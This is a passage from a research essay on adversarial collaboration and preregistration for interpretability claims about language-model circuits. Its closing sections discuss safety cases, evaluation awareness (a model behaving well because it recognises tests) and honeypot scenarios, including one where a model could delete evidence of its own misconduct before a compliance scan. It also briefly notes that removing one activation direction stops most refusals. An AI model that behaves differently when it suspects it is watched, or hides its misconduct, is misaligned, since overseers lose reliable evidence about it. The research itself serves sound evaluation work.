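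### Other collaborations in the programme

Cogitate's second experiment uses distraction to make people miss some images, so that researchers can compare seen and unseen ones. The consortium has preregistered it for fMRI and MEG. A separate adversarial collaboration is studying animals, which allows recordings from single neurons. Such recordings could show whether IIT's prediction failed because of the sparse electrodes.

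Another project, Intrepid, compares IIT with accounts that explain consciousness through the brain's predictions. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments. The blind spot is the part of the visual field where the eye has no receptors. IIT predicts that differences in the connections between neurons should distort how people experience space, even where the neurons are inactive. The researchers designed this experiment mainly to test IIT, and expect the project's other experiments to provide more evidence about its rivals. They plan to combine all the results in a Bayesian comparison. This seems fairer than choosing one experiment to suit everyone, provided that the theories are tested equally hard.

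### What participants gained and what it cost

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers the team coded as "complicated". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Five thought their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

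Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project. They spent a lot of time negotiating definitions and methods, though some felt this prevented arguments later. Most also thought the research was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Serious conflicts were rare. Twenty-seven of the 29 participants would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

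These figures are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, but nobody who had started a collaboration and abandoned it replied, and the answers about quality and changes of mind are self-reported. The neutral arbiters' observations are more useful here because the arbiters had no theory to defend. They noticed that each team, left alone, would have chosen different methods and reached confident conclusions that contradicted the other's. Something similar happened with induction heads, where changing the metric reversed which heads seemed to matter more.

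### What would be different with neural networks

Many of Cogitate's difficulties would not arise in tests on a neural network. The consortium could not record from single neurons, and had only 12 electrodes in an area crucial to one of the theories. In a neural network, researchers can record every unit on every input.

Researchers who study neural networks can also intervene on them. Cogitate recorded brain activity but did not alter it, although the two theories' predictions differ about what would happen if someone did. IIT's proponents predict that a person whose prefrontal cortex was selectively inactivated would still experience faces, apart from anything the prefrontal cortex itself contributes to the experience. According to GNWT, that region is necessary. The obvious test is an ablation, which is hardly possible in a healthy person but routine in a neural network.

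Experiments on networks are also much faster. Cogitate took seven years from its first meeting to the *Nature* paper, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments on addition take two days to reproduce. Researchers can repeat a run exactly, and they can train a hundred small networks from scratch to see whether a result holds.

However, explanations of neural networks often leave more unspecified than theories of consciousness do. IIT and GNWT had been in print for years and had named defenders who could say which predictions mattered most. The coset account of the permutation networks and the heuristics account of addition leave open details that a decisive test would depend on. If an experiment goes against such an account, its proponents can fill in the missing details afterwards, and it may be unclear whether they have clarified the account or replaced it.

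Because experiments on neural networks are easy to run, a dated prediction about a network that anyone can download is weaker evidence of foresight than one about data that do not exist yet. Nobody could have known Cogitate's results before the laboratories had scanned the participants, so the predictions were plainly made in advance. With a public model such as GPT-J, either team could run the decisive ablation privately in an afternoon and then present the result as a prediction. Even honest researchers may have seen something similar while exploring the model.

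## How would rival camps commit to conflicting predictions in advance?

No two interpretability teams appear to have taken every step of an adversarial test, but researchers in this and other fields have proposed or tried most of the steps separately. The following protocol combines them:

1. The camps agree on the behaviour, the exact version of the network and the set of inputs. In the dispute over addition, for example, they could choose GPT-J, all sums of two numbers below 100 and one wording of the prompt.
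2. Each camp lists the results that its account forbids, with any extra assumptions behind them.
3. They choose interventions for which the accounts forbid different results. Each camp nominates equally many, so neither can fill the list with experiments that suit it.
4. They fix the type of ablation, the measure of success, the controls and the margin by which a result may miss a prediction.
5. They appoint a neutral party, who will draw prompts and random seeds that neither camp has seen and run the experiment.
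6. They write down what every possible result would mean, including results that contradict both accounts, and deposit the plan with a public registry. Only then does the neutral party start.

This is roughly Cogitate's procedure. As Melloni and colleagues describe it, the two sides agree on a design and record their predictions before anyone collects data.

### Making the predictions specific

A camp may find it hard to say what its account forbids if the other camp designed the experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from the Intrepid project, describes this problem. Every theory in the project has to make a prediction for every experiment, but if an experiment does not test a theory directly, the prediction may depend on auxiliary hypotheses, and the theory's supporters then have little confidence in it. Looking for experiments for which every theory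 makes a prediction can also lead to tests of peripheral claims.

Defenders of the heuristics account of addition, for instance, would need an auxiliary hypothesis about where GPT-J's later neurons get their information. They could still commit to a prediction if they stated this hypothesis and how probable they thought it was, so that everyone knew what a failed prediction would count against.

Stating the margin for error as a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) can also cause problems. In Intrepid's *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, one theory allows for a "modest" effect, defined as one that reaches a modestly significant p-value. But the same effect becomes more significant with more participants, so whether it counts as modest depends partly on the size of the study. A margin stated as an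 effect size, such as five percentage points, avoids this.

The Intrepid researchers also simulated each theory's predicted results, so they could check before the real experiment that their analysis can tell the theories apart. Interpretability researchers could go further and build two toy networks, one for each account. If the planned analysis cannot distinguish these networks, there is no point in running it on the real model.

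The camps could choose between the nominated interventions by calculating each one's expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits this quantity into information about which family of models is right and information about the numerical settings within each family. Rival camps need the first kind. If they consider both accounts equally likely, and the accounts predict success rates of 20% and 60% after an intervention, one trial provides about 0.125 bits of it on average. That is about 17 times the 0.007 bits a trial would provide if the accounts predicted 45% and 55%.

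Technical details can also decide the outcome. To ablate an attention head, researchers attach a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a value while the model runs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a hook in the wrong place can remove the wrong quantity. Accuracy is a poor measure near its floor, where it cannot fall further, and near its ceiling, where it is too coarse to show small effects. If each account comes with a circuit, the circuits should have the same number of components, since a larger one has more chances to include whatever matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) matches circuit size in every comparison and keeps a separate set of prompts for the final test.

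In Intrepid, a second laboratory in Toronto repeats the Glasgow team's experiment with the same scripts. Rerunning the same code on a neural network would only reproduce the same numbers, so the neutral party should write its own code, which could expose a misplaced hook.

### Inputs on which the accounts disagree

Vision scientists have a method for finding inputs that separate rival models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared nine neural networks as models of how people recognise handwritten digits. Such networks classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits rarely show which network is most like a person. The researchers therefore generated images on which two networks disagreed. To find an image x that network A sees as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximised this score:

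c(x) = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if both networks are confident and disagree. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, the score is 0.8. If B gave 0.6 for a 7 instead of 0.1, the score would drop to 0.4. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, adjusted the image step by step to raise the score, and kept images that reached at least 0.75.

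Thirty people then judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Nobody can agree with both networks about a controversial image, so every judgement counts against one or both of them. When both networks had learned only to match images to labels, the images often looked meaningless to people. The network that best predicted people's judgements had instead learned what images of each digit look like, but it did not fully predict those judgements.

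If this method were applied to rival circuits, the language model would take the place of the people. Two teams with different IOI circuits could search for prompts on which one circuit strongly favours "Mary" and the other "John", and then see which name the full model prefers. They would need to agree on the ablation first. They should also search only among inputs that both accounts cover, because a nonsense string might separate the circuits very well without testing anything either team had claimed to explain.

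A related search compares one circuit with the full model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, giving a million pairs. They measured how far the circuit's next-token probabilities departed from the model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. The three tasks were IOI, naming the next parameter in a Python function's description ("docstring"), and completing a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a number above 43 ("greater-than").

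| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active on these. The greater-than circuit did much better, and even in its ten worst cases it gave the same top answer as the model.

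The circuits look somewhat worse in these figures than in the usual tests because the replacement activations could come from a prompt with a different object and place, whereas only the names differed in the original IOI data. This change does not seem to have caused the romantic pattern, since the pattern was even clearer in earlier runs with a single replacement prompt.

This study did not include a rival explanation, but its results suggest where to look for one. Another team could claim that a particular head outside the IOI circuit responds to romantic objects, and predict that ablating this head changes the model's output much more for "kiss" and "necklace" than for other objects. Defenders of the published circuit would have to predict little change for any object.

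Rival camps can also look for conflicting predictions in the model's mistakes. Zhang and Geng (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, including the original one. With mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one case, restoring some omitted attention heads raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on held-out prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Two circuits that match the model equally well on correct answers may therefore predict different errors.

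The discriminating inputs may also lie outside the data that both camps normally use. Lee and colleagues' imagined translation model is such a case. Its data contain no male nurses or female doctors, so they cannot show whether the neuron that makes it choose the masculine "El doctor" in Spanish responds to doctors or to men. The two readings predict:

| Person in the sentence | Neuron responds to doctors | Neuron responds to men | In the usual data? |
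|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active | Yes |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active | No |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive | No |

If the camps agreed to use only inputs from the usual data, they would rule out both of the useful sentences. But the neuron may behave differently outside that data. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found on text formatted as chat, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The camps should therefore state beforehand whether their claims extend to the new sentences. Otherwise, the loser can say that the result concerns a different mechanism.

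### Scoring the result

An invented example shows how to weigh the evidence. After an ablation, account A predicts that the model will succeed on 20% of prompts, while account B predicts 60%. The neutral party runs 50 trials, and the model succeeds in 26 of them. To compare the accounts, one divides the probability of this result under B by its probability under A:

(0.6/0.2)²⁶ × (0.4/0.8)²⁴ = 3²⁶/2²⁴ ≈ 150,000

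The result is about 150,000 times as probable under B as under A. People who started with different opinions can all use this number. Someone who had considered A a thousand times as likely as B should now consider B about 150 times as likely as A. The calculation assumes independent trials, though, so 50 prompts from a single template would give weaker evidence.

Now suppose the model succeeds in 19 trials. The ratio is then 3¹⁹/2³¹, or about 0.54, which leaves the odds near even, although both accounts have failed. A predicted 10 successes with a standard error of 2.8, and B predicted 30 with a standard error of 3.5, so the result is about 3.2 standard errors from each. If A were right, the model would succeed 19 or more times in only about one experiment in 400.

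The camps therefore need a test of each prediction by itself as well as a comparison. They could agree that a prediction survives only if the result is within two standard errors of it:

| Successes in 50 trials | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Both predictions fail |
| 5–15 | A's prediction survives and B's fails |
| 16–23 | Both predictions fail |
| 24–36 | B's prediction survives and A's fails |
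| 37–50 | Both predictions fail |

A correct prediction would fail this test by bad luck roughly one time in 20. The test can also disagree with the odds, because the odds only compare the two accounts, and an account can do much better than a bad rival and still be wrong. With 23 successes in 50 trials, the odds favour B by about 700 to 1, although B's prediction just fails. If the success rate stayed at 46% over 500 trials, the odds for B would exceed 10²⁸ to 1, but its prediction would be more than six standard errors from the result.

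Odds also work for vague predictions. If B had predicted only that the success rate would be between 40% and 80%, with every value equally likely, then 30 successes would give B less than half as much support as the exact prediction of 60% would. With 19 successes, the odds would favour B's range over A's prediction by about 12 to 1. So a camp that is unsure of its number can give a range, but it will get less support than it would have with the exact number if that number turns out to be right.

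In *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) argue that adversarial collaboration has made little progress in neuroscience because its advocates have focused too much on falsifying theories. They want rival theorists to compare how well each theory accounts for the data instead. A study can then be worth doing even if it decides nothing by itself, and researchers can track the support for each theory over time.

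This would suit interpretability, where one ablation is rarely conclusive. If a second, independent experiment favoured A by 20:1, the odds for B in the first example would fall from 150,000:1 to a combined 7,500:1. But the camps would still have to test each prediction by itself, because if both accounts were wrong, the combined odds could still strongly favour the less wrong one.

### The record so far

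Preregistration is still unusual in research on the inner workings of AI models, but one study reports in full how its predictions turned out. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned a rule and then lost it. One model learned to rate "she" as more likely than "he" after "Sue cried because", and by step 925 of training it got 94% of such test items right. By step 3,500 its accuracy was close to zero, although the training text had not changed.

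Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed (52%), 12 failed (29%) and 8 could not be scored (19%). They had also named seven results that would count as serious failures, and two of these occurred. Only six of the predictions are listed under the rule's mechanism. Three of those passed, one failed and two could not be scored. A pass rate depends on how bold the predictions were, so 52% does not show that the work was weak, but readers seldom learn that a study's predictions failed so often.

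Some predictions could not be scored because the experiments failed validity checks that the researchers had also fixed in advance. A prediction did not count if the measuring instrument failed its test or if an intervention damaged unrelated abilities. In one experiment, the researchers changed some of the training text so that it contradicted the rule. The middle amount of changed text also harmed unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so they discarded the result, even though it would have counted as a success.

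The study also compared two explanations of the loss: either the model had lost the whole construction (erasure), or it had kept the construction but a general preference for "he" had become stronger than the rule (displacement). Li and Sreedhar favour displacement, partly because the model still chose "he" after "Tom cried because". But a model that had forgotten the rule and always preferred "he" would do the same.

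One registered prediction was that the model's average preference for "she" over "he" would cross zero when its accuracy collapsed. In both runs that passed the instrument check, it crossed zero within 100 training steps of the collapse. But this was a safe prediction, because accuracy also depends on which pronoun the model prefers. A committed defender of erasure would probably have raised both points before the experiment, but the same team wrote both hypotheses.

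*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds for its explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. On the original network, the explanation missed the threshold for reproducing the behaviour: the discrepancy was 1.74 times the allowed size. It passed the other three trivially. One compared the explanation's weights with those of the network, from which the explanation had been built. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions.

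The original method predicted these effects poorly, with correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. Its replacement is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from rounding, so it could hardly fail. The paper acknowledges this and treats the comparisons between separately trained networks as the real test, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

Preregistration can also commit researchers to how they will present a result. The plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preregistered study of IOI circuits, included one abstract for each direction the result could take, all written before the main run.

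### Repairing a protocol midway

A camp that replaces a failing method during the test, as happened with the bracket network, can accidentally or deliberately turn a test into a formality. But refusing all changes would also be unreasonable, because software has bugs. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe three preregistered studies in which a language model proposed rules for tasks such as scheduling. Each study needed one repair:

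| Problem | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | The program stopped after 37 pairs of test cases, because the code for replacing unusable cases covered only half of each pair | Extend the code to both halves, as the registered plan already required |
| An impossible setting | Twenty simulated workers each needed a payment of at least 3, but the budget was 50, so no rule could pass | Raise the budget to 100 |
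| A silent error | Scoring one rule altered the data for the next, so all rules got the same score | Give every rule a fresh copy of the data |

None of the repairs changed a criterion for success. The first came after data collection had begun, so the researchers had to show that the existing 37 pairs were still valid, and they published a check that anyone can rerun. They made the other two repairs after trial runs, before collecting any data.

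All three problems could arise in an ablation study. A misplaced hook is especially dangerous because, like the third problem, it produces plausible numbers and no error message. Chen and colleagues say their checklist for repairs has not been validated and that choosing the new settings still involved judgement. Rival camps could limit that judgement by requiring both sides to approve every change. Intrepid similarly requires both laboratories and the leading proponents of all three theories to agree to any amendment, and the researchers must publish the reason for it.

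Li and Sreedhar's study gives an example of a fair amendment. They tried to restore the lost rule by adding supporting examples to the training text, but failed. One possible excuse was that about a third of the examples arrived after the model had already lost the rule. They registered an amendment and reran the experiment with all the examples before that point. The attempt failed again in all three runs.

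### What if a camp already knows the result?

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) examines studies that use language models in place of human participants. She discusses the objection that researchers can run these experiments cheaply before registering them, and quotes economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

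Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can keep changing the prompt or the model until they get the result they want, without readers knowing. In a simulation, she measured anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Her template therefore asks researchers to report which prompts and models they tried before registering. Anyone who lied about this would be making a false statement on the record.

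Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger safeguard. Researchers register their experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried in advance. They tested this on tasks with a known answer, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In about 73% of cases, a setup that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next. They then preregistered a test of their own method, and six of the seven setups that had given a false result on the previous model did not do so on the new one.

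This safeguard works less well for mechanistic explanations, because an account of GPT-J does not cover the next model, which may add numbers differently. But if the networks are small, the neutral party can train new ones after the camps have registered their predictions. In the dispute over permutations, both camps could have made predictions about a hundred networks that had not yet been trained. For a large public model, the best available substitute is to use new prompts and an intervention that neither camp reports having tried. This is a weaker safeguard, because a large effect will probably be the same on new prompts.

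Secretly seeing the results before predicting them does less harm when there are two camps. If both camps have looked, they will predict the same result and there is nothing to test. If only B's camp has looked, its successful prediction is weak evidence for B's account, but A's account has still failed if it does rule out the result. But B's camp could have tried many interventions and nominated only those whose results contradict A's account. Letting each camp nominate the same number of interventions reduces this advantage. So does requiring a written derivation of each prediction, because a prediction that does not follow from an account cannot support it.

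### Does registration stifle exploration?

Critics also worry that researchers who have to follow a registered plan will miss unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro takes this seriously but points out that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, and that they can register a second study to confirm what they find. The romantic objects in the IOI task are a good candidate for a second study, since nobody had predicted the pattern.

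Plans can also include choices that depend on early results. In Vaccaro's example, researchers write down before a pilot that they will make the task easier if accuracy is below 20% and harder if it is above 90%. For an ablation, the camps could agree to remove fewer heads if the pilot leaves the model unable to answer anything.

Vaccaro concedes that any single plan is arbitrary, because a different prompt or ablation might have given a different result, but suggests that researchers can register a set of variations and a rule for combining the results. Rival camps could register zero, mean and resample ablation in this way. If A's prediction held only under zero ablation, its defenders could not report that result alone.

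## How many interventions does it take to establish a claim about a mechanism?

A registered plan must also specify how many interventions the neutral party should run. The number depends on how close the true value is to the claimed threshold, and on whether the claim is about one set of components or all sets. For example, a hundred interventions can be enough to show that some set of three attention heads carries an answer, but showing that no set of two does can take hundreds of thousands.

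### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness score does not show by itself whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore proposed five statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. They applied them to published circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction:

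| Test | Null hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model each do better on about half of the inputs | All four fail |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the model gets scores unrelated to the full model's | Only induction passes |
| Minimality | Removing any of the circuit's connections matters more than removing an irrelevant one | Induction passes, IOI and greater-than fail, and the paper contradicts itself on docstring |
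| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | IOI and greater-than pass against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, docstring and induction against those with 30% |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time | All four pass against random circuits from the rest of the model |

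In the first three tests, a circuit passes if the data do not contradict the null hypothesis. A pass is weak evidence, because a test with few prompts rarely rejects the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The failures are more informative. The equivalence test allowed a circuit to do better than the model on 40% to 60% of inputs, but the IOI circuit did so on only 24% and the other three on 3% to 10%. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections barely changed its faithfulness. The team also tested two small networks compiled from programs, whose exact circuits were known, and those circuits passed all three tests.

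In the last two tests, a circuit passes only if the data contradict the null hypothesis. This is a better design, but it compares the circuit with a random one, which is much easier to outperform than a rival explanation.

### The least a claim can cost

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the minimum number of interventions a claim requires. The preprint is new, and nobody appears to have independently checked its proofs or experiments. In the paper, researchers certify a claim when they accept it under a rule that would have at most a 5% chance of accepting it if it were false (or another chosen error level, α).

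In the simplest case, a team claims that swapping the outputs of one set of heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. Each intervention either succeeds or fails. The team can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 0.95/0.90 after every success and by 0.05/0.10 after every failure, and accept the claim if the score ever reaches 20. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the score does not grow on average, since 0.9 × 0.95/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05/0.10 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the score shrinks on average. In both cases, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the team continues, so the team can check the result after every intervention.

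If the true rate is 95%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

per intervention. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 180 interventions. He and colleagues prove that no valid rule that is sure to accept the true claim can need fewer on average. The bound rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions |
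|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,300 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 21,000 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. Lowering the error level from 5% to 1% raises that number by only about half.

The 0.0167 is an example of what He and colleagues call the information distance, D*. In general, many possible mechanisms would make a claim false, and the cost depends on the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism θ:

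D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ′ is a mechanism that would make the claim false, Pₐ gives the probabilities of the possible results of experiment a, wₐ is the share of trials that use that experiment, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The expected number of trials is at least ln(1/α)/D*.

### Experiments that can never decide

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is non-identifiability again, and the remedy is a different experiment. He and colleagues compare two networks of four noisy units that differ in phi, the quantity from integrated information theory. Phi is 0.28 bits in the first network, where every unit reads the other three, and 0 in the second, where the units form a chain. Two steps after an experimenter sets the input, the output matches it 57.8% of the time in both networks, so only comparing inputs with outputs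 at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20:1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials.

A claim about phi can also be true by a wide margin and still take many interventions to certify. To calculate phi, one tries different ways of cutting the network's connections, picks the cut that does the least damage *per connection*, and reports the *total* damage from that cut. A tiny change in the network can change which cut is picked, and phi then jumps. Near one such jump, phi exceeds 0.5 bits by 0.39, but the number of interventions needed to certify that it exceeds 0.5 grows without limit as the network approaches the jump.

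### Same accuracy, different circuits

Circuit size jumps in a similar way. He and colleagues define it as the smallest number of attention heads whose swap succeeds more often than some threshold. For IOI, they patch the heads' outputs at the last token from one prompt into another that differs only in which name is repeated. They count the swap as a success if the model then prefers the first prompt's answer.

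They measured this in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ only in the random seed used in training. All five get at least 98.9% of the prompts right. With a threshold of 90%, each model needs two heads, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. With a threshold of 95%, three models still need two heads, but the other two need three.

That difference is smaller than it sounds, because the best pair's success rate only varies between 90.5% and 97.5%. The pairs are also similar, since each has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from 0. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so these models may well share a mechanism that is more concentrated in some models than in others.

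Thirty small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, varied more. All learned to tell with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, but at the 90% threshold ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Two teams could therefore correctly report different circuit sizes for equally accurate networks.

### Predicting the cost in advance

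He and colleagues also tested larger models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the team searched for promising sets of heads and tried them on thousands of prompts. They then wrote down claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", with thresholds from 50% to 98%, and predicted how many interventions each would need. They saved the claims and predictions in a file and stored its hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file, with the results. This is weaker than a public registry because outsiders cannot check the file's date.

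The team certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which the team had designed to contain it 80% of the time. The three claims they failed to certify all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. In those cases, the most-tested sets succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, which was too close to the threshold to certify the claims within the 200,000 interventions allowed.

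The team registered only claims that had already passed a trial run, so the 220 successes do not mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. The accurate predictions of the resources needed are the more useful result, because rival camps could use a similar trial run to find out whether they have enough resources for a test.

The usual alternative is to try every candidate on the same batch of prompts and accept the claim if the best one scores above the threshold. In the six GPT-2 models (the five above and OpenAI's original), this method with 100 prompts accepted claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time. With 106 or more candidates, one is likely to score above its true rate by luck. Mistaking 89.5% for more than 90% is harmless for many purposes, but not when the threshold is used to choose between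 two accounts.

### "Some circuit suffices" and "no smaller one does"

The claim that some set of three heads suffices is existential, so one successful set proves it. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 576 attention heads, He and colleagues needed only 100 interventions to certify that three heads suffice for naming capitals. The number of interventions depends on how early a successful set appears on the team's list of candidates, so the number of possible sets hardly matters.

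To show that no smaller set suffices, the team has to rule out every smaller set. For the same model and task, this took 1,152 interventions for the single heads and 331,456 for the 165,600 pairs. Most pairs needed only two interventions each, since a set that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Testing many sets does not require a stricter error level, because if the claim is false, at least one smaller set reaches the 90% threshold, and the team can accept the claim only by wrongly ruling out that set. The chance of that is at most 5%.

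Together, the two results show that the smallest circuit in this model has exactly three heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model in the same family, needs exactly two for the same task and is just as accurate. To show that the smallest circuit has four heads, the team would also have to rule out every set of three. Qwen2.5-3B has almost 32 million such sets, so this would take more than 60 million interventions.

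### Two camps with a certificate each

Two rival explanations can both be certified, because showing that one set of heads suffices does not show that no other set does. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee used 110 interventions to certify that patching three Name Mover Heads restores more than 90% of the logit difference on IOI. The smallest set that passed He and colleagues' test in the same model also has three heads, but all are S-Inhibition Heads. Both results can be right, since the two sets are successive steps in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

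Asiaee also certified the same 90% recovery for circuits of 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads, and says that certification makes the measured number reliable but does not show that the explanation captures the causal structure. The same limit applies to directions in the activations. He and colleagues certified for several models that removing a single direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, but they did not certify that it is the only direction with this effect.

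### A claim that excludes a rival

A camp could try to exclude every rival at once by proving that its set S is the only one that suffices. The exhaustive search over pairs in the five GPT-2 models that differ by seed comes close, since it excludes any rival account that names a different pair, but it does not cover larger sets, MLP layers or earlier tokens. Swapping all the heads outside S at once would not prove that S is unique either. Even if the answer stayed the same, swapping a smaller set outside S might change it, because some heads counteract others.

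It is cheaper to exclude one particular rival. The claim must then be false under every version of the rival account, which requires an experiment for which

- account B says that the success rate is at most b;
- account A says that it is at least a, where a is greater than b.

Suppose camp A says that the heads in S carry the answer directly, while camp B says that S matters only through its effect on another set, T. The neutral party swaps the outputs of S but holds T at its normal values. A predicts that the answer changes at least 80% of the time, and B predicts at most 20%. To exclude B, the test must show that the true rate exceeds 20%. If the true rate is 80%, this takes a minimum of about four interventions. Tests by He et al. typically took three times the minimum, so a dozen might be enough. If the predictions were 55% and 45% and the true rate were 55%, the minimum would be about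 150.

Excluding B does not establish A. If the true rate were 50%, it would take at least about 13 interventions to show that it exceeds 20%, and about as many to show that it is below 80%, so both accounts would fail.

The number of interventions is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle when the rival explanations make bold, conflicting predictions. Getting B's defenders to commit to a value of b is harder. If they allow other components to take over to whatever extent, their account is compatible with every success rate. The information distance is then zero, and no number of repetitions of this experiment can rule out their account.

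## What must a settled dispute deliver before a safety claim can rest on it?

Winning an adversarial test shows that the rival explanation made a false prediction about one network under the test conditions. To support a claim that an AI system is safe, the result must also hold under other conditions.

A safety claim states that a system will rarely or never cause some kind of harm in real use. A safety case argues for such a claim by dividing it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has this form. The company argues from its experience with earlier models and from an alignment assessment (tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that found no dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own. It also argues that the model could not have undermined the assessment, and in doing so considers whether the model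 can tell a test from real use.

### When the choice of explanation matters

The permutation networks can be run on every input, which establishes their accuracy whether they multiply matrices or compare cosets, so a claim about accuracy doesn't require settling that dispute. A language model can't be run on every input, so a safety claim about it has to extend from tested conditions to untested ones. If both rival explanations support the extension, it doesn't matter which is right. If only one does, the safety claim is no better supported than that explanation.

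Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test. One explanation is that it has general dispositions that make it behave well everywhere. Another is that it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves well partly for that reason.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. A model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests, but takes only 10% of real situations for tests. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 9% of the time otherwise. Its rates of misbehaviour are then

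in tests: 0.2 × 9% = 1.8%
in real use: 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%

If the dispositions account were right, the 1.8% and 8.1% rates would be the same. At a rate of 1.8%, a set of a hundred test scenarios would show no misbehaviour about one time in six. Running thousands of similar scenarios would reveal the 1.8% rate, but never the 8.1% rate.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in any of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful action in about 11%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic tried to separate the two accounts of this behaviour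 by steering.

The team chose 14 activation directions that might represent such a suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The team computed the other four from the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

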